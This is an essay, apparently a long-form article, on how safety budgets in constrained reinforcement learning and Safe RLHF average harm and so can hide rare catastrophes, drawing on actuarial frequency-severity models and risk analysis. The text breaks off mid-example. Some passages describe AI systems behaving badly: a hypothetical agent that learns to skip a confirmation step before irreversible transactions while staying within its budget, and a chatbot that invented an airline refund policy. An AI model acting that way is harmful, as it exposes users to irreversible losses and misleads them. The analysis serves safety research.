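# Separating frequent minor harms from rare severe ones in AI safety constraints

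## What do safety budget, frequency and severity mean?

A safety budget is an upper limit on the harm, usually the average harm, that an AI system may cause. Such budgets come from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the actions that earn more. The reward alone may not account for harm. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm that learns to assemble a product by trial and error and may damage itself, the plant or people nearby as it learns. Developers can therefore attach a second number, a cost, to undesirable actions and require the average total cost to stay within a budget. More recently, they have trained language models the same way, using a score for harmful answers as the cost.

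An average total combines how often a system does harm with how much harm it does each time. Insurers record these separately, as frequency and severity. An insurer with thousands of claims for scraped bumpers and one with a few ruinous malpractice suits may pay out the same sum in an average year but need very different reserves. The same difference could matter for an AI system that causes many small harms and, very rarely, a catastrophic one. Once their terms are matched, work in insurance and AI safety could help determine whether a single budget can describe such a system.

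### The insurer's terms

In their insurance pricing textbook for the Casualty Actuarial Society, Werner and Modlin (2016) start from exposure, the basic unit of risk. In homeowners insurance, one exposure is one house insured for one year. In American workers' compensation, the usual unit is $100 of annual payroll. For an AI system, the natural units are tasks, conversations or, for a self-driving car, miles. The choice matters because total harm grows with use. If a chatbot gives one harmful answer in 10,000, it gives 100 a day when it produces a million answers a day and 1,000 a day when it produces ten million, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

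Frequency is the number of claims divided by the number of exposures. In Werner and Modlin's worked example, 100,000 claims on 2,000,000 exposures give a frequency of 5%. Severity is the total loss divided by the number of claims, so $300 million in losses over 100,000 claims gives a severity of $3,000. Frequency times severity is the average loss per exposure, which insurers call the pure premium. In this example it is $150. When these terms are applied to AI, a harmful event takes the place of a claim, and the size of the harm takes the place of the loss.

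Severity in that calculation is the average loss per claim, but actuaries also use the word for the size of a single loss. The second sense is more useful where catastrophes are possible, because very different losses can have the same average. An average of $3,000 could come from 100,000 claims of $3,000 each, or from 99,900 claims of $2,000 and 100 claims of about $1 million.

The aggregate loss, written S, is the sum of all harms over a period such as a year. S varies from year to year, because both the number of events and their sizes vary. Its expected value, E[S], is the average over all the ways the year could go:

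E[S] = exposure × frequency × average severity

With Werner and Modlin's figures that is 2,000,000 × 5% × $3,000, or $300 million. A harm profile contains more than this. It is the full description of how often harms of each size occur, and E[S] is one number that follows from it. (To get from a harm profile to the odds of a bad year, actuaries often use the compound Poisson model, in which a random number of events each brings an independent random loss.)

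According to *Loss Data and Insurance Activities*, a chapter of an open actuarial textbook, insurers traditionally set prices by starting with the expected, or average, cost and then adding margins for the riskiness of the product, expenses and profit. A safety budget on average harm corresponds to the first step, with no margin for risk unless the developer adds one.

In AI training, a "cost" is whatever number a developer assigned, or a model learned, for an undesirable action or output. The term is defined more loosely than an insurer's "loss", which is an amount of money that somebody has to pay.

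### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical form of a safety budget is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Achiam and colleagues credit to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It builds on the ordinary Markov decision process. At each step t the system is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward r_t and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The constrained version adds a cost c_t at every step and a budget d:

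maximise J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

E is the average over all the runs the policy could produce. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. At γ = 0.99, a harm a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as the same harm now. The framework also allows several costs, each with its own limit, so a developer does not have to put every kind of harm into one budget.

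The developer's choice of c determines what the budget measures. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) mentions two options: an indicator that the system has entered an unsafe state, or a measure of the damage there. The indicator is 1 for unsafe and 0 otherwise, so J_C becomes a discounted count of unsafe steps, which reflects frequency but not severity. With a damage measure, J_C reflects both, but only as a combined effect.

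The limit applies to the average cost across runs, so individual runs may exceed it. Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route with an expected cost of 30 or a slow one with an expected cost of 10, and the budget is 20. A policy that chooses between the routes at random, with equal probability, meets the budget exactly, although every trip on the fast route has an expected cost above 20. The theory allows such policies, and the best policy may well have to randomise.

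A stricter alternative is to require c_t ≤ d at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque limits on robot joints, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware. They also note that such hard constraints are difficult to learn, and that engineers often enforce them with a separate filter on the system's actions. Limiting expected total cost is the more popular approach. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposes constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for research on safe exploration, which means avoiding harm while a system is still learning.

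### A budget for a language model

Developers commonly adapt language models to human preferences with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning tunes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) added a budget to this procedure.

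Their crowdworkers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, ranging from privacy violation to terrorism. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model C on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. C gives unsafe answers a score above zero and safe answers a score below zero.

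The rule they wanted was C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every answer y to every prompt x. That is the strict, step-by-step kind of constraint, and Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, explain why it is hard to train for: every possible response would have to stay under the limit. So Dai and colleagues relaxed the rule to an average:

maximise E[R(y, x)] subject to E[C(y, x)] ≤ d

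This is a CMDP in which the whole answer receives one cost, at its last word. The constraint in the original paper is E[C] + d ≤ 0, so d is the negative of the budget. The budget was 0 in the first training round and −3 in the other two.

The training worked quite well by the researchers' measure. On their evaluation prompts, many of them written to provoke harmful answers, human raters judged 53.08% of the starting model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In insurance terms, these percentages are frequencies, and the exposure is the number of answers. They don't measure severity, because raters only classified each answer as harmful or harmless.

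Dai and colleagues fit the cost score C so that 1/(1 + e^−C) is the probability that people find an answer more harmful than an imaginary answer on the border between safe and unsafe. A score of 3 then means a probability of about 95%, and a score of 6 about 99.8%. The second answer is more clearly unsafe, but nobody has established that it would do twice the damage, so the score has no unit of severity. Safe answers also offset harmful ones in the average because their scores are negative. If 80% of a model's answers scored −5 and the other 20% scored +5, the average would be −3, within the budget of the later rounds.

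Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, find other faults in the learned cost. Training on rankings can give a harmless answer a cost above zero just because the answers it was compared with were more harmless. In their tests, words such as "dangerous" also raised the cost of refusals. They replace the cost model with a classifier trained on safe and unsafe labels, but still constrain the average cost, arguing that enforcing safety on each answer would make the optimisation brittle.

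Researchers still use this form. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends it from single answers to conversations with no fixed end. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also requires every policy executed during training, including experimental variants, to meet all the harmlessness limits.

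### The price of a unit of cost

To train under a budget, developers usually turn the constraint into a charge. They introduce a number λ, zero or larger, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximise

J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, this amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc in place of r. Each unit of cost reduces the reward by λ, which Kushwaha and colleagues interpret as a price. Suppose one answer has reward 10 and cost 2, and a more cautious answer has reward 7 and cost 0. The first answer scores higher when λ is 1 (8 versus 7), but lower when λ is 3 (4 versus 7).

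Nobody has to guess the right price in advance, because training can find it. After each round of updates the algorithm compares the measured average cost with the budget and adjusts:

λ ← λ + α(J_C(π) − d)

Here α is a small step size, and λ never falls below zero. When the policy exceeds the budget, λ rises and pushes it towards behaviour that uses less of the budget. λ falls when the policy is under budget. If the process settles, either the policy uses exactly the whole budget or λ is zero and the budget makes no difference. The final λ also indicates roughly how much more reward the best policy could get if the developer loosened the budget by one unit.

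Dai and colleagues used a variant of this rule that adjusts the logarithm of λ and estimates J_C with a moving average of recent cost scores. They compared it with seven fixed values of λ between 0.01 and 100. The highest and lowest values improved one of the two goals at the expense of the other, and even the moderate values, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjustable λ.

The penalty per unit of cost, whether fixed or adjustable, is the same for every unit at any given moment. A single event with a cost of 1,000 therefore incurs the same total penalty as a thousand events with a cost of 1 each.

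### Three systems with the same expected harm

Three hypothetical AI systems, A, B and C, each carry out 10 million tasks a year under a budget of 20,000 harm units a year. One harm unit is the damage done by a minor incident, such as a wrongly cancelled booking that takes a customer an hour to put right. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| System | Minor harms, 1 unit each | Severe harm | Expected harm per year |
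|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 a year | 1,000,000 units, at a rate of 0.01 a year | 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 20,000 |
| B | 20,000 a year | none | 20,000 + 0 = 20,000 |
| C | 10,000 a year | 200,000 units, at a rate of 0.05 a year | 10,000 + 0.05 × 200,000 = 20,000 |

The rates are long-run averages, so 0.01 a year means one event per century and 0.05 a year means one every twenty years. The totals add up harms over the year without discounting, as an insurer's aggregate loss does.

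All three systems have an expected annual harm exactly equal to the budget, so a constraint on expected annual harm accepts them all. They also receive the same penalty at any given λ, although A could do fifty years' worth of budgeted harm in a single event. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) criticise expected-cost limits for this equal treatment of rare severe events and frequent mild ones.

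The comparison rests on the judgement that A's catastrophe is as bad as a million minor incidents. An insurer can often take such a figure from invoices and court awards, but for many harms that an AI system might cause, somebody has to choose it. If the catastrophe were judged as bad as two million minor incidents, A would have an expected harm of 30,000 and would fail the same test.

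## What does a limit on average harm fail to see, and when is it enough?

Systems A, B and C all pass the same test because the test uses only their expected harm. Risk analysts objected to this kind of summary long before developers applied it to AI. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define a risk by the answers to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario gives a triplet,

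(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)

where sᵢ describes the scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ is the damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets. According to the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), the nuclear industry and its American regulator make particular use of this definition.

To draw the set as a curve, an analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst. The height of the curve at x is then the chance of damage of at least x. Kaplan and Garrick also draw the curve with frequencies, which suits systems that do harm many times a year. For the three invented systems, some points on the curves are:

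| System | Events a year of at least 1 unit | At least 100,000 units | At least 500,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 10,000.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

Kaplan and Garrick reject the common definition of risk as probability times consequence, because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap. When there are several scenarios, the sum of these products is the mean of the risk curve, and they argue that a single number is "not a big enough concept" for risk. Even one curve may not be enough, since analysts are seldom sure of the frequencies, so Kaplan and Garrick recommend a family of curves, each with a stated level of confidence.

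A's curve is lower than B's for minor harms and higher for severe ones, so neither system is plainly safer. If one curve were lower for harms of every size, comparing averages would identify the safer system. Nozick, in *Improbable Is Not Impossible*, notes that such curves usually cross.

Kaplan and Garrick would rather show decision makers the curves, along with what each option costs. They also doubt that a risk can be judged acceptable in isolation, because that depends on the benefits and on whether a cheap change would reduce it. A developer who fixes a budget d before training is judging a risk acceptable in isolation.

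### Haimes and the partitioned method

Yacov Haimes, a systems engineer who worked on water resources, named the problem in the title of a 1992 lecture, *Risk of Extreme Events and the Fallacy of the Expected Value*. His *Water System Complexity and the Misuse of Modeling and Optimization* illustrates it with groundwater that may contain the solvent trichloroethylene. A 10% chance of 2 parts per billion adds 0.2 parts per billion to the expected concentration, the same as a 1-in-100,000 chance of 20,000 parts per billion, which would be a disaster.

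Haimes argues that managers care more about the case in front of them than about the average over all similar cases. They also know that their superiors will punish one disaster, however many good decisions came before it. That explains how managers behave, but it's a weak reason for the public to share their priorities. A manager who fears a scandal might neglect frequent harms that do more damage in total.

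Asbeck and Haimes had proposed an alternative in 1984, the partitioned multiobjective risk method. An analyst divides the possible damage X into ranges, typically three, and works out the average within each. With boundaries β₁ and β₂, these conditional expectations are

f₂ = E[X | X ≤ β₁]

f₃ = E[X | β₁ < X ≤ β₂]

f₄ = E[X | X > β₂]

The analyst keeps the ordinary average as f₅ and uses f₁ for the cost of reducing the risk. *Risk Assessment and Management for National Interdependent Infrastructure and Economic Systems* (Haimes, 2006) plots f₁ against both f₄ and f₅, so decision makers can see how far extra spending reduces both extreme and average damage.

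On its own, f₄ leaves out how often extreme damage happens. Let X be A's total harm in a year and put β₂ at 100,000 units. A year with a catastrophe brings about 1,010,000 units, so f₄ stays close to that figure whether such years come once a century or once a decade. An analyst has to report the frequency of each range as well, or else set the boundary by probability, for example at the worst 5% of years. (In finance, the average over a fixed share of worst cases is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR.)

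The result also depends on guesses about rare events. *Generalized Quantification of Risk Associated with Extreme Events* (Mitsiopoulos and Haimes, 1989) points out that flood records, for example, contain few observations, so f₄ changes with the distribution one assumes. Moving the boundary also changes it. The ordinary average depends on the same guesses, though less visibly. Half of A's expected harm comes from an event that its operators will probably never see.

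### Trading minor harms for catastrophic risk

Suppose the developer of A halves its minor harms, from 10,000 to 5,000 a year. That frees 5,000 units of the budget, enough for the catastrophe rate to rise from 0.010 to 0.015 a year:

5,000 + 0.015 × 1,000,000 = 20,000

The average gap between catastrophes falls from 100 years to about 67, and the system still passes. It would probably look safer, too, because users would report half as many incidents and there would still be an 86% chance of a decade without a catastrophe, if catastrophes arrive independently at a constant rate.

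This trade can happen without anyone intending it. Fewer minor harms lower the penalty weight λ, and the algorithm then shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. If A completes more tasks when it skips a slow confirmation step before irreversible transactions, reducing minor harms lets it skip that step and stay within the limit on average harm. The trade won't happen if the riskier behaviour earns no extra reward, but the limit itself doesn't prevent it.

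In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied a related trade in language models, which they call safety compensation, where safe answers with negative costs offset unsafe ones. They started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training it further under the average constraint did not make it safer.

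They then replaced each cost C with max(C, 0), so that safe answers count as zero and can't offset unsafe ones. The number of unsafe answers fell. Their rule requires the average of max(C, 0) to be zero, which restores the ban on unsafe answers that Dai and colleagues had given up. If a developer relaxed the rule to allow an average above zero, one answer with a cost of 10 would again count the same as ten answers with a cost of 1.

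### Costs that do not measure severity

The arithmetic for A assumes that the cost reflects the size of each harm. Many evaluations of language models record only whether an answer is safe. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) criticises this practice and uses a separate checklist of possible harms for each prompt. Its main measure is still an unsafe rate, the share of answers with at least one listed harm and no valid exemption. One prompt asked about inhaling gas from cream canisters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro described the pleasant sensations with too little warning, while MiniMax-M3 also gave production steps and ways to obtain the gas. Each response counts as one unsafe answer in its model's rate.

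Some evaluators grade severity and then discard the grade. The policy in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) separates low from high severity in most of its categories, but labels all high-severity content "unsafe". An article that promotes a conspiracy theory therefore gets the same label as material that sexually exploits children.

The costs that Dai and colleagues learn from comparisons take many values, but they reflect only how reliably people agree about which answer is more harmful. If 99.99% of people would judge a catastrophe more harmful than a wrongly cancelled booking, the gap between the two costs is ln(0.9999 / 0.0001), or about 9.2 points. The gap would be the same whether the catastrophe was a thousand or a million times worse, because people would give the same labels.

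The effect on the three systems is large. Suppose a minor harm has a learned score of 1 and either of the severe harms has a score of 10.2:

| System | Expected harm units a year | Expected 0/1 cost a year | Expected learned score a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 10,000.01 | 10,000.1 |
| B | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| C | 20,000 | 10,000.05 | 10,000.5 |

With either substitute for harm units, A now looks half as harmful as B, and the catastrophe barely registers.

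*Safe for Whom?* (2025) uses more informative labels, with separate scales from 1 to 7 for the likelihood and severity of harm to a user. These are still ratings, so a severity of 7 is not necessarily seven times as bad as a severity of 1. Multiplying the two ratings would give the same score to a virtually certain trivial harm (7 × 1) and a negligible chance of the gravest harm (1 × 7).

### The defence from expected utility

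A defender of the single budget can reply that these are faults in the scale, and that the average is fine once the scale is right. The argument comes from expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalized in the 1940s. They set out conditions for consistent preferences between gambles. One condition is that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z. Another is that mixing the same third gamble into two options, with the same probability, shouldn't change which of the two they prefer. Anyone who meets all the conditions chooses as if they had given every outcome a number, its utility, and picked the option with the highest expected utility.

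On this view, a decision maker needs only the average, provided that the numbers being averaged already reflect any risk aversion. Similarly, Paté-Cornell (2025) writes in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that an expected loss is not enough for a risk-averse decision maker, who gives more weight to extremes, but that the utility function already includes this risk aversion.

Suppose, for instance, that the badness of a single harm of x units is x^1.1. A minor harm still counts as 1, but A's catastrophe counts as about 3.98 million and C's as about 678,000. Expected badness is then about 49,800 for A, 43,900 for C and 20,000 for B, so only B is within a budget of 20,000. Halving A's minor harms would now offset a rise of only 0.0013 in the catastrophe rate, compared with 0.005 before.

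This answers much of the criticism well. Haimes's groundwater example shows that concentration is a poor measure of badness, and a better measure would separate the two cases. The theory also applies to one-off choices, so it doesn't need luck to even out over many similar cases. Kaplan and Garrick accept that a utility function can make risk curves comparable, but object that the calculation discards a lot of information. An engineer needs that information to know what to fix, though a decision maker who has settled on a utility function can choose between A and B without it.

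The theory supports an average more directly than a budget. Under the theory, the developer should maximise a single expected utility, in which harm and reward can trade at a fixed rate, like a fixed λ, and there is no particular reason to stop at d. A CMDP also adds up the harm from separate steps, while people may care about the total in a way that a simple sum doesn't capture. If the ten-thousandth cancelled booking in a day is worse than the first because the help desk can no longer cope, its harm depends on what has already gone wrong, and the developer would have to include the running total in the system's state.

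### What the defence requires

Somebody has to set exchange rates between different harms. This is possible for some decisions, and *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes applications that include choosing sites for airports and other large facilities. But it was harder in the Maumee River basin, where planners had to balance costs in dollars, soil erosion in tons and flood risk in acres. Haimes reports that the planning board cared more about what a further improvement was worth at the current levels than about absolute values. Fixed weights would have hidden those choices. The users of a large AI system don't have a planning board, and they are likely to disagree about the weights.

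The defence also depends on having probabilities. Suppose A's developer thinks the catastrophe rate is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.019 a year. The average is still 0.01 and the expected harm is still 20,000, but the true figure is either 11,000 or 29,000. Under expected utility theory, a developer making a single choice that nobody can revise should use the average. A developer who can run more tests before release has good reason to keep the two possibilities separate. Kaplan and Garrick do this with a family of curves, and they add an "other" category for scenarios nobody has thought of. For some heavy-tailed harms, the expected loss may not be finite.

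*Catastrophical Risk* (2002) goes further and argues that expected utility can be insensitive to small-probability events. The argument assumes that utilities have a limit, so no outcome can count as worse than some fixed amount. A clear preference between two options will then survive any change that affects only a sufficiently improbable event. It is debatable whether this is a defect, since a decision maker has to ignore some remote possibilities. The insensitivity matters for a budget if the developer caps the harm assigned to a catastrophe too low.

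Finally, the scale has to account for losses that nobody can recover from. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, separate the chance of a failure, the chance that it causes harm and the average severity, and then multiply them into one expected loss. They apply this to Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated system lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 and nearly exhausted its capital. In their estimate, better oversight, including a way to halt trading within five minutes, would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million:

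0.98 × 0.15 × $500 million ≈ $74 million

That could mean a 15% chance of losing $500 million, which would probably have bankrupted the firm. A 98% chance of losing $75 million gives almost the same expected loss, and the firm might well have survived it. A utility scale that treats bankruptcy as far worse than its dollar cost would distinguish the two, but an expected loss in dollars does not.

More activity doesn't remove the problem. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson calls it a fallacy that an insurer reduces its risk by insuring more ships. The average loss per ship becomes more predictable, but the possible total loss grows. Ten independent copies of A would cause one catastrophe every ten years on average. *Catastrophical Risk* points out that if the harm is irreversible, developers can't learn the right precautions by trial and error. The training rule that raises λ after costs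 exceed the budget would respond too late.

A limit on average harm is enough for B. Its harms are similar in size and common enough to count, and a customer can fix each one in an hour. A developer who knows that B has no severe failures can reasonably give it a single budget. But this is hard to know, because for most of a century A's incident log would contain only the same kind of minor harms.

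### Whether many small harms can outweigh a grave one

Some philosophers deny that a correct exchange rate between minor and severe harms always exists, but Alastair Norcross, in *Comparing Harms* (1997), defends adding harms up. He argues that enough injuries slightly less bad than death would be worse than one death, a larger number of slightly milder injuries would be worse still, and so on down to headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, enough headaches are worse than a death. Norcross also notes that a lower speed limit would save lives, yet most people accept the extra deaths for the convenience of driving faster.

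T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), imagines that Jones, who works at a television station, is trapped under equipment and getting painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free Jones now by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, or wait an hour until the match ends. Scanlon thinks they should act at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as Jones's and the viewers' complaints can't be added together.

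In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve argues that smaller harms can add up to outweigh a grave one, but only if they are serious enough in comparison with it. On this view, saving many people from being permanently bedridden can outweigh saving one life, but sparing people a very minor harm cannot, however many people are spared. Adding a third option can also change which of the original two is right, because it can change which harms count. Voorhoeve accepts this, although it conflicts with the consistency required by expected utility theory.

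This disagreement affects how to assess A. Each minor incident takes an hour of a customer's time, and a million hours is about 114 years, so someone who agrees with Norcross could plausibly treat A's catastrophe as equivalent to one death. Scanlon and Voorhoeve would not treat any number of cancelled bookings as equivalent to a death, so a developer who agreed with them would need a separate limit for deaths. The case is less clear if the catastrophe consists of many moderate losses, such as a million people each losing a week's wages, because no individual harm is then as grave as a death.

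Risk makes it harder to justify setting a separate limit at any particular level. Jones is certainly in pain, whereas A has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year. Almost every useful activity carries some chance of killing someone, so if the smallest chance of a death outweighed every minor benefit, nobody could permit driving. People who reject Norcross's conclusion still have to say how small a chance of grave harm is tolerable, and that figure would be the limit.

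## How do actuaries model how often losses occur and how large they are?

To limit minor and grave harms separately, a developer has to estimate each kind on its own and still be able to work out the total. Actuaries do this with the collective risk model, which writes the aggregate loss for a period as

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

Here N is the number of harmful events, and X₁, X₂ and so on are their sizes. N is also random, so the number of terms in the sum changes from year to year. In *M2 Collective Risk Modelling*, Avanzi (2024) assumes that the sizes are independent draws from one distribution and don't depend on N. A year with more events than usual therefore has a larger expected total, but the events are no larger on average.

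Actuaries usually start by modeling N with a Poisson distribution. If the expected number of events is λ, the probability of exactly k events is e^(−λ)λ^k / k!. (This λ is unrelated to the penalty weight in constrained training, which is also written λ.) The number of failures across many independent tasks, each with a tiny chance of going wrong, follows this distribution almost exactly, so it's a reasonable first guess for a system that carries out 10 million tasks a year. When N is Poisson, the distribution of S is called compound Poisson.

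### The mean and the variance

Suppose first that N is known to be n. The expected total is then nE[X], and the variance is nVar(X), because the variances of independent losses add up. Averaging the expected total over the possible values of N gives the earlier formula for expected harm, with E[N] in place of exposure × frequency:

E[S] = E[N]E[X]

The variance of S has two sources. The sizes vary for any given number of events, and the number of events varies as well:

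Var(S) = E[N]Var(X) + Var(N)E[X]²

A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, so both E[N] and Var(N) are λ. Since Var(X) + E[X]² is the same as E[X²], the formula becomes

Var(S) = λE[X²]

Rare large losses matter so much because the variance depends on the square of the loss size. One loss a year of size 1,000 adds 1,000,000 to the variance, while a thousand losses of size 1 add only 1,000.

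For system A, with its 10,000 minor harms a year and one catastrophe a century, the variance is

10,000 × 1² + 0.01 × 1,000,000² = 10,000 + 10,000,000,000

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 100,000 harm units. The catastrophe accounts for half of A's mean and 99.9999% of its variance. The same calculation for all three systems gives:

| System | Mean | Standard deviation | Years with no severe harm | Years with a total above 20,000 |
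|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | about 100,000 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| B | 20,000 | about 141 | 100% | about 50% |
| C | 20,000 | about 44,700 | 95.1% | 4.9% |

The standard deviation clearly distinguishes the systems, but it doesn't describe a typical year for A. In 99% of years A has no catastrophe and records about 10,000 units, half its budget. In a year with one catastrophe it records about 1,010,000, so it never has a year close to its average.

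The last column shows a problem with monitoring a budget by comparing each year's recorded harm with the limit. B's total varies slightly around 20,000, so B would fail this check about every other year, while A would fail it about once a century, and only after the catastrophe had happened.

### Splitting losses by size

In a compound Poisson model, actuaries can choose a threshold M and call losses above it large and the rest small. The small losses and the large losses then form two independent compound Poisson processes.

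To see why, let q be the probability that an event is large. The probability of exactly j small and k large events is the probability of j + k events in all, times the probability that exactly k of them are large:

e^(−λ) λ^(j+k) / (j+k)! × (j+k)! / (j! k!) × (1−q)^j q^k

The factorials of j + k cancel, and the rest separates into two factors:

[e^(−λ(1−q)) (λ(1−q))^j / j!] × [e^(−λq) (λq)^k / k!]

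The left factor is the Poisson probability of j events at rate λ(1−q), and the right factor is that of k events at rate λq. Because the joint probability is the product of the two, the counts are independent. The loss sizes within each group are still independent draws, from the part of the distribution below or above M, so each group has its own compound Poisson total.

For A, q is about one in a million at any threshold between 1 and 1,000,000 units. A year with few minor harms is no evidence about whether a catastrophe will happen soon.

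The property justifies fitting the two parts separately. Avanzi recommends this for insurance, where everyday and catastrophic claims often have very different distributions. An actuary can use a simple distribution for the small claims and a heavier-tailed one for the large claims, then combine them to get the distribution of the total. The property also makes separate limits natural, since each part has its own rate and size distribution, but it doesn't determine where either limit should be. A limit of 0.01 a year on the rate of severe harms would have blocked the trade in which A halved its minor harms and let catastrophes become 50% more frequent.

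All of this depends on the Poisson count. If a system had exactly 100 harmful events every year, then 97 small ones would mean three large ones, and the two counts would be perfectly dependent. More often, the trouble is that counts vary by more than a Poisson distribution allows. Avanzi attributes some of this extra variation to conditions such as the weather, which change the rate itself from one year to the next. Homer and Rosengarten, in *A Method for Efficient Simulation of the Collective Risk Model*, show that the correlation between small and large totals is proportional to

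Var(N) − E[N]

which is zero for a Poisson count. In their example the count averages 527 claims with a variance of about 17,900, and the correlation is 57%.

A faulty update to an AI system could raise the rates of minor and severe harms together, as bad weather does with small and large insurance claims. A developer could still limit the two kinds of harm separately, but would be wrong to treat them as independent when calculating the odds of a bad year.

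### Fitting counts and sizes

Actuaries also fit the number of losses separately from their sizes, because they have different evidence for each. The Actuarial Community's *Aggregate Loss Models* (2021) uses data from a Wisconsin property fund that had 1,110 policies in 2010. All of them are evidence about frequency, but only the 403 with claims are evidence about severity. The mean loss among those 403 was $90,966, far above the median of $9,378, partly because a single claim of $12.9 million made up about 35% of the total. Without that claim, the estimated frequency would barely change, but the mean would fall by about a third.

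The frequency and size of losses also depend on different factors. A driver's mileage affects how often they have collisions, while the price of the car affects how much a collision costs. Likewise, a confirmation step before each payment could make an AI agent's mistaken payments rarer, and a spending limit could make them smaller. A developer who modelled only the average total loss would have trouble telling which safeguard had worked.

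Frequency and severity can move in opposite directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, estimates that an index of incidents involving frontier AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years, although the number of incidents roughly quadrupled. The largest losses seem to have grown over the same period, from a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy to a lawsuit over lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. According to the report, its incident data are noisy and cover a short period. A few prominent lawsuits are also weak evidence of a trend in severity. But a developer who tracked only the incident rate would miss any increase in severity.

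Records often leave out small losses, which makes counts hard to compare. If losses arrive at a Poisson rate λ and an insurer pays only for those whose size X exceeds a deductible d, then by the splitting property its payments arrive at the lower Poisson rate λ × Pr(X > d). Similarly, a database that lists only serious AI incidents measures the rate of incidents above a threshold, and that rate will change if the editors change what they count as "serious".

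### The Tweedie model

Some actuaries prefer to fit the total loss in one step. The Tweedie distribution is the total of a Poisson number of losses whose sizes follow a gamma distribution, a family of skewed curves with fairly thin tails. It allows for an exact zero, which suits policies without claims, and it has a simple relation between mean and variance:

E[S] = μ and Var(S) = φμ^p, with p between 1 and 2

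An actuary can then fit one regression for μ. In exchange, the model ties frequency to severity. The Actuarial Community gives the frequency as

λ = μ^(2−p) / (φ(2−p))

so the average severity, μ/λ, is proportional to μ^(p−1). The Actuarial Community uses p = 1.2 for a set of medical expenses. At that value, if φ stays the same, anything that doubles the expected loss must multiply the frequency by 1.74 and the average severity by 1.15. No factor can make losses rarer and larger at the same time.

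That is a serious restriction for a system like A, whose developer might make minor harms rarer and catastrophes more likely. Denuit and Trufin (2016), in *Beyond the Tweedie Reserving Model*, also object to gamma-distributed sizes, and return to modeling counts and payments separately so that they can use more general severity distributions. The Tweedie model is a sensible choice for losses of roughly the same kind, such as A's minor harms alone.

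### Panjer's recursion

To find the chance that S exceeds some limit, an actuary needs the whole distribution of S, not just its mean and standard deviation. Listing every combination of counts and sizes quickly becomes impractical. In 1981 Harry Panjer published a faster method. It requires sizes in whole units, so actuaries first round continuous losses to, say, the nearest $100. According to the textbook *Nonlife Actuarial Models*, the count's distribution must also belong to a particular class, which includes the Poisson.

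Let gⱼ be the probability that a loss has size j, and f(s) the probability that the total is s. If every loss is at least one unit, the recursion for a Poisson count is

f(0) = e^(−λ)

f(s) = (λ/s) × [1g₁f(s−1) + 2g₂f(s−2) + … + sg_s f(0)]

The second line follows from the splitting property. Losses of size j arrive at their own Poisson rate, λgⱼ, and any Poisson count with mean m satisfies k × Pr(k) = m × Pr(k−1). So if periods with a total other than s count as zero, losses of size j contribute jλgⱼf(s−j) to the average total. The contributions of all sizes add up to s × f(s), and dividing by s gives the recursion.

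The lecture notes *M4 Approximations for Compound Distributions* work through a small case. Losses arrive at a rate of 0.8 per period, and their sizes are 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. The products λjgⱼ are then 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the first four probabilities are

f(0) = e^(−0.8) = 0.449

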